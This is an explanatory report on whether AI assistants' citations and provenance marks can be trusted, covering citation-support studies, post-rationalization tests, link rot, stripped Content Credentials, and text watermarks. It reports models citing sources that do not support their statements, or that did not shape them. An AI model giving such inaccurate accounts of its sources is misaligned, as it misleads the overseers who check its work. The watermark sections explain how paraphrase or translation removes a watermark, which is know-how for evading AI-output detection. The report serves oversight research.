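Zhao and colleagues consider misused real sources more common than invented ones and harder to detect. In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the problem with SourceCheckup, which automatically checks whether the sources a model cites support its statements. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50% to 90% of answers from the seven models they tested were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

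The figure for whole answers sounds worse partly because a single unsupported statement makes the whole answer fail. If an answer had ten statements and each had a 95% chance of being supported, all ten would be supported about 60% of the time.

GPT-4o is now an old model. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers newer ones, which answered unsolved research questions in biomedicine. Another model then judged whether each real paper they cited supported the claim beside it:

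| Model | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

Nearly all the papers that Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 cited existed, so a check that only looked up whether each paper exists would have passed them. GLM-5.1 also invented sources, mostly clinical trial registration numbers, and its 97 real citations are too few for a reliable rate. The large middle category, partial support, matters most in the drug example. If the trial found fewer deaths only in patients over 75, a sentence claiming fewer deaths among all patients would have partial support at best.

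These results probably understate how well the models would do on everyday questions, because an unsolved problem may have no paper that fully supports an answer. The results also depend on the judge, and the share of wrong papers fell from 15.9% to 10.6% when Claude Opus did the judging.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as judges of citations chosen to be difficult. Of these, 98% had a working link and 79% led to a relevant source, but only 18% led to one that supported the claim. The best judge of support, Claude Opus 4.6, had an F1 score of 0.75, though its lead over the others was within the margin of error. A judge would get that score if a quarter of the citations it approved were bad and it rejected a quarter of the good ones. Such a judge can help an overseer decide what to read first, but it is too error-prone to be the only check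 on a claim about deaths.

Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools with retrieval also hallucinated, at rates of 17% to 33% (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

Human authors misuse sources too. In 2015, Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 studies that compared statements in medical journals with the papers they cited. About 25% of the statements misrepresented the source in some way, and about 12% did so seriously. In 2025, they pooled 46 studies and found lower rates of about 17% and 8%.

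The 8% rate of serious human errors is not far below the 10.6% to 15.9% rate of wrong papers in *OpenBioRQ*, although the two measures use different definitions and the models had harder questions. An overseer who would spot-check a junior colleague's citations should therefore check an assistant's at least as carefully, especially since the assistant produces far more of them.

### Citations attached after the answer

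*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalization for when a model writes a claim from memory and then cites a document that seems to support it. The paper defines a citation as faithful if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to write the statement. Ordinary audits of citation support check only the second condition.

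To test the third, they gave questions and five retrieved passages to Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite documents. After it answered, they took a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A model that relied on the original passage should not then cite the altered document.

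When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document for the statement 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for relevant documents it had not cited before and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the cases in which the statement reappeared in the new answer, about two-thirds of the total.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

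Citations moved like this for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control was a run without the added words, and it matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. For those passages, the rate is 11% to 20% when counting only citations for the claim in question. Counting any citation of the altered passage raises it to between 79% and 90%, but the model had cited all those passages before they were altered, so this higher rate doesn't measure the effect of the added words.

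Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had built from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. This is unsurprising, since the reward did not depend on which passage the agent cited. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. However, the researchers supplied the passages, so the agents could not search as they normally would.

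Neither experiment measures how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. A model that relied on the right passage could still be confused by a planted phrase, and the test would miss a model that answered entirely from memory but kept citing the same passage. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains the claim's words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The tests do show that a few matching words can be enough to make a model cite a passage. Both models date from 2024, and current assistants could be better or worse.

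*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model to trace how a retrieval system attaches citations. They found that the decision to cite a passage is separable from whether the statement came from that passage. This makes it more plausible that post-rationalization also happens when nobody has planted a phrase.

### What ProvenAI measured

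A model may also use a document without citing it. For each answer, *ProvenAI* therefore separately lists the documents the software retrieved, the ones the model cited, and the ones whose removal changed the answer.

The questions came from HotpotQA, a test in which each answer requires information from two Wikipedia articles that annotators have identified. The software gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, ten documents per question. The model answered 53.53% of the 7,405 questions correctly, and its citations scored 71.55%. The citation score balances the share of cited articles that the annotators had listed against the share of listed articles that the model cited. It compares only titles, so it does not show that any passage supports the answer.

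The 18-point gap means the model often found the right articles but still failed the question. Some of its answers may have been correct but worded in ways the simple text comparison did not recognise. In either case, a good list of sources was poor evidence that the answer was correct.

To estimate influence, the software removes one document at a time and has the model answer again. It compares the new answer with the original:

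influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Both changes range from 0, for no difference, to 1, for nothing in common. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question and meets a minimum that excludes tiny scores.

The worked example asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identified both as American and cited exactly the two articles that the annotators had listed. The removals gave a different picture:

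| | Influential | Weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

A citation check alone would have passed this answer and missed seven uncited documents that shifted the output. *ProvenAI* suggests that articles about other American film-makers reinforced the model's answer.

The example is weaker than it looks, because removing almost any of the ten documents changed most of the answer. Their average influence score was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so even the cited article with "weak" influence must have scored at least 0.65. The score does not distinguish a changed conclusion from the same conclusion reworded, so the seven documents may have affected little more than the phrasing.

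It can also miss real influence. If removing the trial lowered the model's probability of writing "30%" from 90% to 60%, the model would still write "30%" and the score could be zero. Comparing the probabilities directly would avoid this, but the software that ran the model did not provide them.

The researchers switched off the influence test for the 7,405 questions because it needs about 11 runs each. *ProvenAI* therefore shows how an auditor could look for uncited influence but does not estimate how common it is.

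### How errors build up along a trail

The briefing might draw on the assistant's report, which cites a news story, which cites a review, which cites a treatment guideline, which cites the trial. If each of these five links represents its source correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole trail is correct about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To raise that to 90%, each link would have to be correct about 98% of the time. In *OpenBioRQ*, 84% of links led to a paper with at least partial support. At that rate, all five links would do so only 42% of the time.

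Errors often occur together. For example, a confusing paper may mislead everyone who cites it. If the errors always occurred together, the five-link trail would be right 90% of the time, the same as a single link.

But errors can also be biased in one direction. Many researchers believed that beta-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, helps damage muscle in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. In a 2009 *BMJ* article, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced this belief by mapping 242 papers and the 675 citations between them that concerned it.

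Only a few of the papers contained relevant experimental data. The four that supported the belief received 94% of the citations to such data, and the other 6% went to the six that weakened or contradicted it. Reviews and other papers without new data then repeated the claim, and some authors cited a hypothesis as established fact. Greenberg counted more than 220,000 citation paths supporting the belief, nearly all based on the same small body of evidence.

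Someone who checked every link in this network could have found where a hypothesis was presented as fact, but would not have found the contrary experiments, because the authors had not cited them. An AI research assistant that finds papers by following citations, or prefers papers with many citations, could inherit the same bias even if every citation it gives is accurate.

An overseer can avoid much of the compounding by comparing the briefing's sentence directly with the trial, which takes one judgement instead of five. The intermediate links still help her find the trial and, if the sentence is wrong, see where the error began.

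### What a checker can learn without access to the system

A person or a model can check whether the source exists with only the claim and the link. Anyone who can also open the source can judge whether it supports the claim, and searching other papers may reveal evidence that the assistant left out. None of this requires the developer's help, though a paywall may block access.

An auditor needs the run log to find out whether a trial was in the assistant's input. But finding it there does not show that it shaped the answer. To test that, someone has to run the system again with different documents.

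Wallat and colleagues propose that if a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer or lead the model to rely on something else. To apply this test, the developer could change 30% to 20% in a copy of the trial, keep the rest of the input the same, and run the assistant several times. If it wrote "20%", it was using the document. If it kept writing "30%" and citing the altered copy, it was probably relying on memory or on another document in the input.

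An outside auditor could imitate this by pasting the altered trial into the public version of the assistant. But she would not have the developer's hidden instructions or the other search results, so her test conditions might be quite different. If the developer had since replaced the model, even an exact copy of the input would show only how the new model behaves.

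## Whether links, signatures and watermarks survive copying and time

A citation that was accurate when the assistant wrote it may be useless by the time an overseer reads it. Links break over time even if nobody edits the document. Signed metadata can stay intact for years on one computer but disappear the first time someone uploads the file. A text watermark survives both time and copying, but it weakens as people rewrite the text.

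### Dead links and changed pages

In *Scholarly Context Not Found*, Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) describe two ways a web reference can fail: link rot, where the page is gone, and content drift, where the address still works but the page has changed since the author cited it.

"Scholarly Context Not Found" examined more than a million web references from over 3.5 million articles in science, technology and medicine, published between 1997 and 2012. It excluded links to other journal articles, which publishers and libraries take more trouble to preserve. For each reference, the study checked whether the page was still online and whether any web archive had a copy from around the time of the citation. Readers could no longer recover the web sources as the author had seen them in one in five of all the articles, and in seven in ten of those that cited any web pages.

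*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) studied content drift in the same collection and found that about three in four references led to changed content. Not every change matters to a reader, but drift is a worse problem for an overseer than a dead link, which at least shows her that something is wrong. If a hospital's web page on the drug said "30%" in March and "3%" when she checked it in June, she might wrongly conclude that the assistant had misquoted it.

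Links to university repositories can break, although these repositories are supposed to be safer than ordinary websites because libraries run many of them to preserve research. Macgregor and Davidson (2026), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, compiled a list of past and present repositories in Europe and found that more than 20% were dead. So were more than 40% of the interfaces through which software collects their records. About 12,000 scholarly works pointed to some 19,000 addresses that no longer worked, and the true number is probably higher because registries of repositories are incomplete. Some new papers cited addresses that were already dead.

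The count of dead repositories includes "zombies", which have reappeared at a new address without redirecting the old links. The documents in a zombie may still exist, so an overseer could find them by searching for their titles, but software that only follows the link would report them missing.

### DOIs that work best in a browser

DOIs are meant to prevent link rot. To test this, Klein and Balakireva (2020), in *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, requested 10,000 randomly chosen DOIs in four ways, first from a commercial cloud server and then from their research institution's network, which had subscriptions to some journals. The table shows how often each method reached a working page:

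| Method | Cloud server | Institution's network |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the page's description only | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Simple request for the page | 53.1% | 76.1% |
| The same request with browser-like settings | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| The Chrome browser | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| All four methods succeeded | 48.3% | 66.9% |

Klein and Balakireva found that more than half of the DOIs they tested from a cloud server failed. Their count was strict, because a DOI failed if any one of the four methods did. Most of the papers behind the failed DOIs were still online, since Chrome reached nearly nine in ten. Publishers' servers responded differently to different visitors. Popular websites behaved similarly, and only 53.6% of the 10,000 most popular web addresses responded successfully to all four methods.

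The difference matters more now that software does much of the checking, because a tool that verifies an assistant's citations may report a real paper as unreachable even though the overseer can open it in her browser. Subscriptions also help. From the institution's network, 84.3% of DOIs for journals it subscribed to passed all four tests, compared with 64.4% of the rest.

A DOI also protects a reference only if the author uses it. *Persistent URIs Must Be Used To Be Persistent* (2016) found that scholars often cited an article by its web page address instead. An AI assistant that cites whatever address its search tool returned would make the same mistake.

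### Saving a dated copy

Someone who cites a web page can have an archive save a copy at the same time. The dated copy deals with both link rot and content drift, because later readers can see the page as it was even if the original has changed or gone. *Going, Going, Still There*, a 2005 paper on an archiving service called WebCite, explained that authors could not rely on general web archives for this, because those archives saved pages on their own schedules and gave authors no way to request a copy of the version they cited.

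An approach called Robust Links stores the original address, the address of the archived copy and the date together, so software can offer the reader either version. Software can also use a related protocol, Memento, to search web archives for the copy closest to a given date.

An AI assistant's software could automatically save a copy of each page it fetches, so that an overseer could later read exactly what the model had received. The copy might have to stay private if the page was behind a paywall.

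A reader who has an archived copy of a source still needs the live link. A copy of a trial report saved in March won't show a retraction that the journal publishes a year later, so someone who trusts only the archive could go on relying on a withdrawn result. The reader would also need the live link if the archive closed.

### What platforms do to Content Credentials

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata. A manifest is useful evidence when it is present, but readers can't conclude anything from a missing one, because people often share files in ways that remove it.

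In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested how major platforms handled a signed file. Reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The test used only one video, but the consistent result leaves little doubt that major platforms normally removed credentials at the time.

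The news site Indicator later posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. All the rates except Instagram's were better than in Indicator's previous audit. But a label does not show that the manifest survived, because a platform can read the credentials during the upload, add a label and then discard them, leaving a viewer who downloads the file with nothing to check. Some failures also began before the upload, because Meta did not seem to add credentials to the images its own AI tool produced.

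### Manifests in news photographs

News publishers have more reason than most to preserve a photograph's history. Every month, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for news media, crawls the sites of a curated list of major publishers around the world. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, the crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each site, downloads each article's lead image and looks for embedded metadata. It skips smaller images, which publishers more often strip of metadata to save bandwidth.

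IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that a July 2026 crawl found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid. Of the other two, one image had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, and without them the share falls to about 0.16%. OpenAI, Adobe and Canva had signed the other 11, so none of those carried a camera maker's signature.

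The share had risen to 0.54% by 1 November, or about 40 of 7,350 images, according to IPTC's *Metawatch*. That is still too few for a reader to expect credentials on a news photograph.

These figures do not measure how often manifests survive, because the crawler collects only published images. There is usually no way to tell from a published image whether the publisher removed a manifest or the photographer never added one. Older kinds of metadata, such as the photographer's name and the copyright notice, are a better guide to how photographs are treated before they reach the reader. In September 2026, 89.3% of the images had no embedded metadata of any kind, up from 80% in a comparable study in 2018.

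Publishers can keep credit information on more of their images if they choose to. *USA Today* had it on none of its images in a 2019 study and on 95% of its lead images in 2026. The studies sampled images differently, but the earlier one would have included lead images, so the improvement is real.

### Recovering a stripped manifest

The main proposed fix is soft binding, which uses a watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy of the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a watermark suits this purpose because it can remain after the manifest in the file is lost.

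*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, modelled how manifests, watermarks and fingerprints would perform together under attack. The Decoder reports that 20 of 60 combinations gave what the study calls high-confidence results. Each of those needed either an intact manifest that matched the file or a watermark that led to such a manifest in storage. The study recommends showing the public only these results and leaving fingerprint matches to forensic investigators.

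Soft binding can work, but the overseer needs a tool that reads the watermark and a repository that still has the manifest. For example, OpenAI said it also put invisible markers in Sora videos, but only its own staff could use the detector, so the markers didn't help a viewer with a stripped copy. Young and colleagues want more research on who should run the repositories. They also expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

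### Signatures that expire or outlive their validity

A manifest may become impossible to check even if nobody copies or edits the file. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months, so signatures like this one could fail before that period ends.

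An independent time-stamp should let people check a manifest after its certificate expires. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that, under the C2PA specifications they analysed, an attacker could replace the time-stamp without detection. In the drug example, the date on the assistant's report would therefore be weak evidence that the report was written before the retraction, at least if someone had a motive to change the date.

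Nikon had the opposite problem, in which a bad signature continues to pass verification. On 27 August 2025, it released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA, and eight days later it confirmed a fault. The photographer Adam Horshack had made the Z6 III sign a picture taken with an uncertified camera. He later made it sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

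Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. This was the right response, but it meant that photographers lost the proof attached to their genuine pictures. Even then, a camera that had not synchronised with Nikon's online service could keep signing new images.

Revoking a certificate also has no effect if the verification software doesn't check for it. The available tools didn't check by default, and Horshack's image failed only when he forced them to. PetaPixel reported the revocation in September, while Golaszewski and colleagues date it to November. When they tested the image in 2026, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

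C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, because a tool that looks up a certificate may reveal which file someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that tools could download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal much less. C2PA's April 2026 version still forbids such lists. An overseer who sees a "valid" result should therefore find out whether her tool checks for revocation.

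### How much editing a text watermark survives

A text watermark needs no cooperation from platforms because it consists of the words themselves, but editing can weaken it. Anthropic expects light editing to leave part of Claude's watermark in place and a complete rewrite to destroy it, though its explanation gives no detection or false-positive rates.

The simple watermark described by Kirchenbauer and colleagues gives a rough idea of the numbers. Suppose again that 65% of the words in a marked text are in their favoured sets, compared with 50% in ordinary text, and that the detector flags any text with a *z* above 4. An editor then replaces one word in four, never two in a row. Each replacement affects two positions, because the favoured set for a word depends on the word before it. Half the text then has only the 50% rate expected by chance. If the words are otherwise independent, the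 detector would perform like this:

| Text | Average *z* | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 4.2 | 60% |
| 200 words, edited | 2.1 | 3% |
| 800 words, edited | 4.2 | 60% |
| 1,600 words, edited | 6.0 | 98% |

A lower detection threshold would catch more of the short texts. At a threshold of 2, the detector would flag about 55% of the edited 200-word texts, but also about 23 of every 1,000 texts that had no watermark. A university that screened 10,000 human-written essays at that threshold would wrongly flag about 230. At a threshold of 4, it would probably flag none.

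Experiments also suggest that a watermark can survive paraphrasing if the text is long enough. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a 2023 follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. A long report could therefore remain identifiable after quite thorough rewriting, but a paraphrased paragraph in an email probably would not.

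Translation is harder for a text watermark to survive. If another tool translates Claude's text, it replaces every word, so the original pattern of words is lost. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, reports that independent researchers have sometimes removed such watermarks by translating or heavily paraphrasing the text. Young and colleagues consider text watermarks too fragile for many uses and left them out of their main analysis.

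Better engineering can raise the detection rates, but there seems to be a limit. Young and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zhang and others, which proves that under certain assumptions any watermark can be removed without making the text noticeably worse. This is because most questions have a vast number of equally good answers, and a watermark is detectable only if it appears in a small share of them, so there are always good answers without it. The proof concerns determined adversaries, so it is little help in estimating how often a watermark will survive a colleague tidying up a briefing.

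### Models that carry no mark

Someone who wants unmarked text may not need to remove a watermark. The software that picks each word adds it, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that doesn't. The developer can include a watermark in the version it recommends but cannot make users keep it.

From January 2027, California will forbid platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering systems whose output lacks a mark that is permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". This may affect what people can easily download, but not the copies they already have. Young and colleagues doubt that such permanent marks are technically feasible.

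People with the most to hide are the most likely to choose a model that doesn't mark its output, so the marks will mainly identify users who weren't trying to conceal anything.

The table compares what an overseer could still use after common kinds of loss. In the last column, "the company" means whichever one ran the website, published the paper, signed the file or held the watermark key.

| Record | Copying the text | Screenshot | Paraphrase | Five years | Company closes |
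|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | Lost if the reader copies only the words | Lost unless the address is visible | Kept if the writer keeps the citation | The page may be gone or different | Usually dead |
| DOI | Lost if the reader copies only the words | Usable if the number is visible | Kept if the writer keeps the citation | Usually works in a browser | Works if a successor updates the address |
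| Link to a dated copy | Lost if the reader copies only the words | Lost unless the address is visible | Kept if the writer keeps the citation | Shows the page as cited, but no later retraction | Works as long as the archive does |
| Content Credentials | Usually lost | Lost, though soft binding may recover an image's manifest | Lost | May fail once the certificate expires | Still in the file, but a stored copy may disappear |
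| Text watermark | Survives if the passage is long enough | Survives in the words, which someone can retype | Weak or lost | Unchanged, if someone still has the key | Unreadable unless someone else has the key |

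## Who has a reason to create and keep the record

Engineers could prevent many of these losses. A platform could leave the manifest in an uploaded file, and an assistant's developer could save a dated copy of every page it cites. But the platform and the developer would bear the cost, and most of the benefit would go to others, such as the overseer reading the briefing. Earlier attempts to record where information came from succeeded or failed largely because of who paid, who benefited and who could refuse.

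### Xanadu at Autodesk

Autodesk, which makes the design program AutoCAD, funded Xanadu from 1988 to 1992. The team already had a version written in the programming language C. According to Wolf's *Wired* article, programmers hired from the research centre Xerox PARC decided to rewrite it in Smalltalk, and that decision split the team and made Autodesk's deadline impossible to meet.

At the San Francisco party, a former Xanadu programmer told Gwern that the team then had to convert the Smalltalk code to C++, and that compiling it took about a week. At that rate, a team can test about 50 complete versions a year. Autodesk gave up the project in August 1992. A company called Memex then hired many of the programmers, but it soon ran short of money and stopped paying them.

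Nelson published a harsh rebuttal of Wolf's article. He had a point, because Miller and colleagues had links, transclusion and detectors running on a server by 1994. But outsiders could not build on that server while the code was closed, and Gwern writes that Nelson insisted on non-disclosure agreements. The code the project released in 1999 was C++ that a program had generated from the Smalltalk, and the programmer Don Hopkins called it "unreadable and practically useless". CERN had put the Web's basic software in the public domain in April 1993, eight months after Autodesk left Xanadu.

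Even with faster computers and open code, Xanadu would still have had a problem with its royalty scheme. A publisher who disliked the terms could stay out and lose nothing, because Xanadu had no readers yet. Gwern thinks copyright holders would have rejected the scheme "with horror and loathing", and that individual owners would have held out for better deals.

Holdouts matter because a document often quotes many sources. If 90% of publishers joined and a report quoted 40 publishers chosen at random, the chance that all 40 had joined would be about 1.5%. Nelson's advance permissions would not have covered quotations from publishers that had not joined.

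### Labels that nobody rewards

The Semantic Web was a less centralised plan. In 2001, Berners-Lee and two colleagues proposed that website owners describe their pages in a form software could read. A page about the drug trial might state the drug, the outcome and who paid for the research. A program could then answer questions by combining thousands of such pages.

That year, the writer Cory Doctorow argued in his essay "Metacrap" that people would not supply these descriptions honestly. People lie when a false label brings them customers, and they skip labelling when it brings them nothing. The drug's manufacturer might label its trial "independent", while a truly independent university might leave the field blank. People also judge their own work poorly. Doctorow put more trust in information that people produce while doing something else, such as the links that Google counted to rank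 pages.

The keywords tag supports his argument. Website owners could once list a page's topics in a hidden tag, and many filled it with popular but unrelated search terms. Google announced in 2009 that it ignored the tag when ranking pages.

But website owners do label their pages when they benefit from it. In 2011 the main search engines launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things such as products, recipes and events. Search engines could show a labelled recipe with its photograph and cooking time, which attracted clicks. By 2016, people who ran schema.org reported that about 31% of pages in a sample of 10 billion used it. Google can also compare a label with the visible page and penalise the site if they don't match. It can do little to check facts that don't appear on the page, such as who really paid for a trial.

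### Why publishers accepted a duty to link

Crossref asked publishers to do work that brought them readers. Twelve publishers founded it in 2000. Without it, they would have needed 66 contracts, one for each pair. The 509 publishers that Crossref counted in its Cited-by service in 2017 would have needed 129,286.

A publisher that joins Crossref pays an annual fee and about a dollar to register each new article. Within 18 months, it also has to start adding DOI links to the reference lists of its current articles. These links take some of its readers to competitors' articles, but it also gains readers through competitors' links. A publisher that refused could still put its articles online, but readers of other journals would have more trouble reaching them.

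Publishers were less willing to share data that mainly helped others. Crossref let them decide whether outsiders could see the reference lists they deposited. When a campaign for open citations began, publishers had made the lists public for only about 1% of articles with deposited references. The share had passed 40% by April 2017, but Elsevier, which sells a citation database called Scopus, did not agree to open its lists until December 2020.

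### Why certificate authorities accepted public logs

Certificate Transparency began after an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011 and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google had no way to look up the certificates that others had issued in its name.

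Google's engineers proposed that certificate authorities record every certificate in public logs. An authority sends each new certificate to a log, whose operator returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day. The authority or the website supplies these promises with the certificate, and the browser checks for them. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

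The authorities do extra work, but website owners get most of the protection. Authorities therefore had little reason to volunteer, particularly those whose logs would expose mistakes. Google responded by making its browser, Chrome, show visitors a full-page warning when a certificate issued after April 2018 lacks the promises. Apple adopted a similar rule that October. An authority may still refuse to log certificates, but hardly any website would buy a certificate that drives visitors away.

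The table compares these systems with a source trail for an AI assistant.

| System | Who does the work | Who benefits most | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xanadu | Publishers and software developers | Readers, critics and quoted authors | Nothing |
| Semantic Web | Website owners | People searching | Nothing |
| Crossref links | Publishers | The same publishers | Fewer readers arrive from other journals |
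| Certificate Transparency | Certificate authorities | Website owners | Browsers show a warning |
| AI source trail | AI developers | Overseers and users | Some users may trust the answers less |

In both successes, the people who had to keep the record could reach the audience they wanted only if they kept it, and others could easily check whether the record was there. Crossref's members controlled each other's access to readers, so nobody had to force them. Google controlled the certificate authorities' access to Chrome's users, so its rule worked even though the authorities gained little themselves.

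### What developers gain and risk

AI developers have some reason to cite web pages. A doctor may prefer an assistant that links to the relevant drug trial. The link also lets her catch a mistake before she blames the company for it. Developers have much less reason to disclose their training data.

In June 2025 a US judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the case. The origin of the copies was central to the dispute, so a complete record of training sources could be worth billions to people suing a developer.

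Run logs can also become evidence in lawsuits. *The New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI won an order for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and a federal judge upheld the order in January 2026. A developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to delete logs as soon as the law allows. An overseer would want the logs kept, but patients and whistleblowers whose questions are in them might also want them deleted.

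### What payment for AI use has delivered

Publishers let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them readers, but AI companies send far fewer. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, reported that in June 2025 Google's crawler fetched 14 pages for every visitor Google sent. The figure was about 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. These ratios leave out some visits from apps, but counting them would not plausibly close the gap.

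Several companies have therefore tried versions of Nelson's royalty. In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private test of pay-per-crawl. When an AI crawler requests a page, the website replies with a price, which the crawler can accept or decline. The developer pays for each fetch, however often it then uses the page. If a journal charged one cent per fetch and the assistant quoted a stored copy of the trial in 10,000 answers, the journal would earn one cent. Neither the journal nor the developer would need to record which answers used the trial.

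RSL, a licensing standard backed by publishers and websites such as Reddit, lets a site state its terms in a file that crawlers can read. A site can ask to be paid each time a model uses its content in an answer, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep a record of sources. But only the developer could count the uses, and it would owe more for each one it recorded, so publishers would need the kind of outside record that Zhao recommends.

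Revenue sharing comes closer to Xanadu. In August 2025 the AI search company Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription, and promised publishers 80% of the revenue. It initially set aside $42.5 million and said it would pay for citations in answers as well as visits. If a subscriber's answers cited 1,000 articles a month and nothing else counted, the publishers' $4 share would come to 0.4 cents per citation. A publisher would need 250,000 citations at that rate to earn $1,000.

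The bigger sums came from flat fees. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. A flat fee suits both parties because neither has to count anything, but that also means there is no record for an overseer to check. These deals suggest Gwern was too pessimistic about copyright holders, who will license their text at a good price. He was closer to right about per-passage royalties, which have so far been a minor part of the business.

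### Platforms that join but do not label

Social media platforms have to spend money to read and display origin marks, and the labels may reduce engagement. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement falls significantly once people know media is AI-generated. If so, a platform that labels diligently loses some of its audience's time to platforms that don't.

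Joining the standards body is less expensive for a platform than keeping manifests. C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had moved from general member to its steering committee, where it can help shape the standard. Google and Meta joined the committee in 2024, but YouTube, which Google owns, was among the eight platforms that removed a test video's credentials in October 2025. Twitter joined in 2021 and left after Elon Musk bought it. TikTok's promotion is therefore weak evidence that it will keep manifests, especially as Indicator found that it labelled only about a third of AI-generated posts.

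### Laws that bind every developer

A developer that marks its text alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year by 2024 but was divided over releasing them, according to *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. A law that also binds the rival removes much of this risk.

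Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that software can recognise the output as artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes that media companies can use their existing editorial procedures to qualify for this exception.

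These duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) attributes the delay to an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million.

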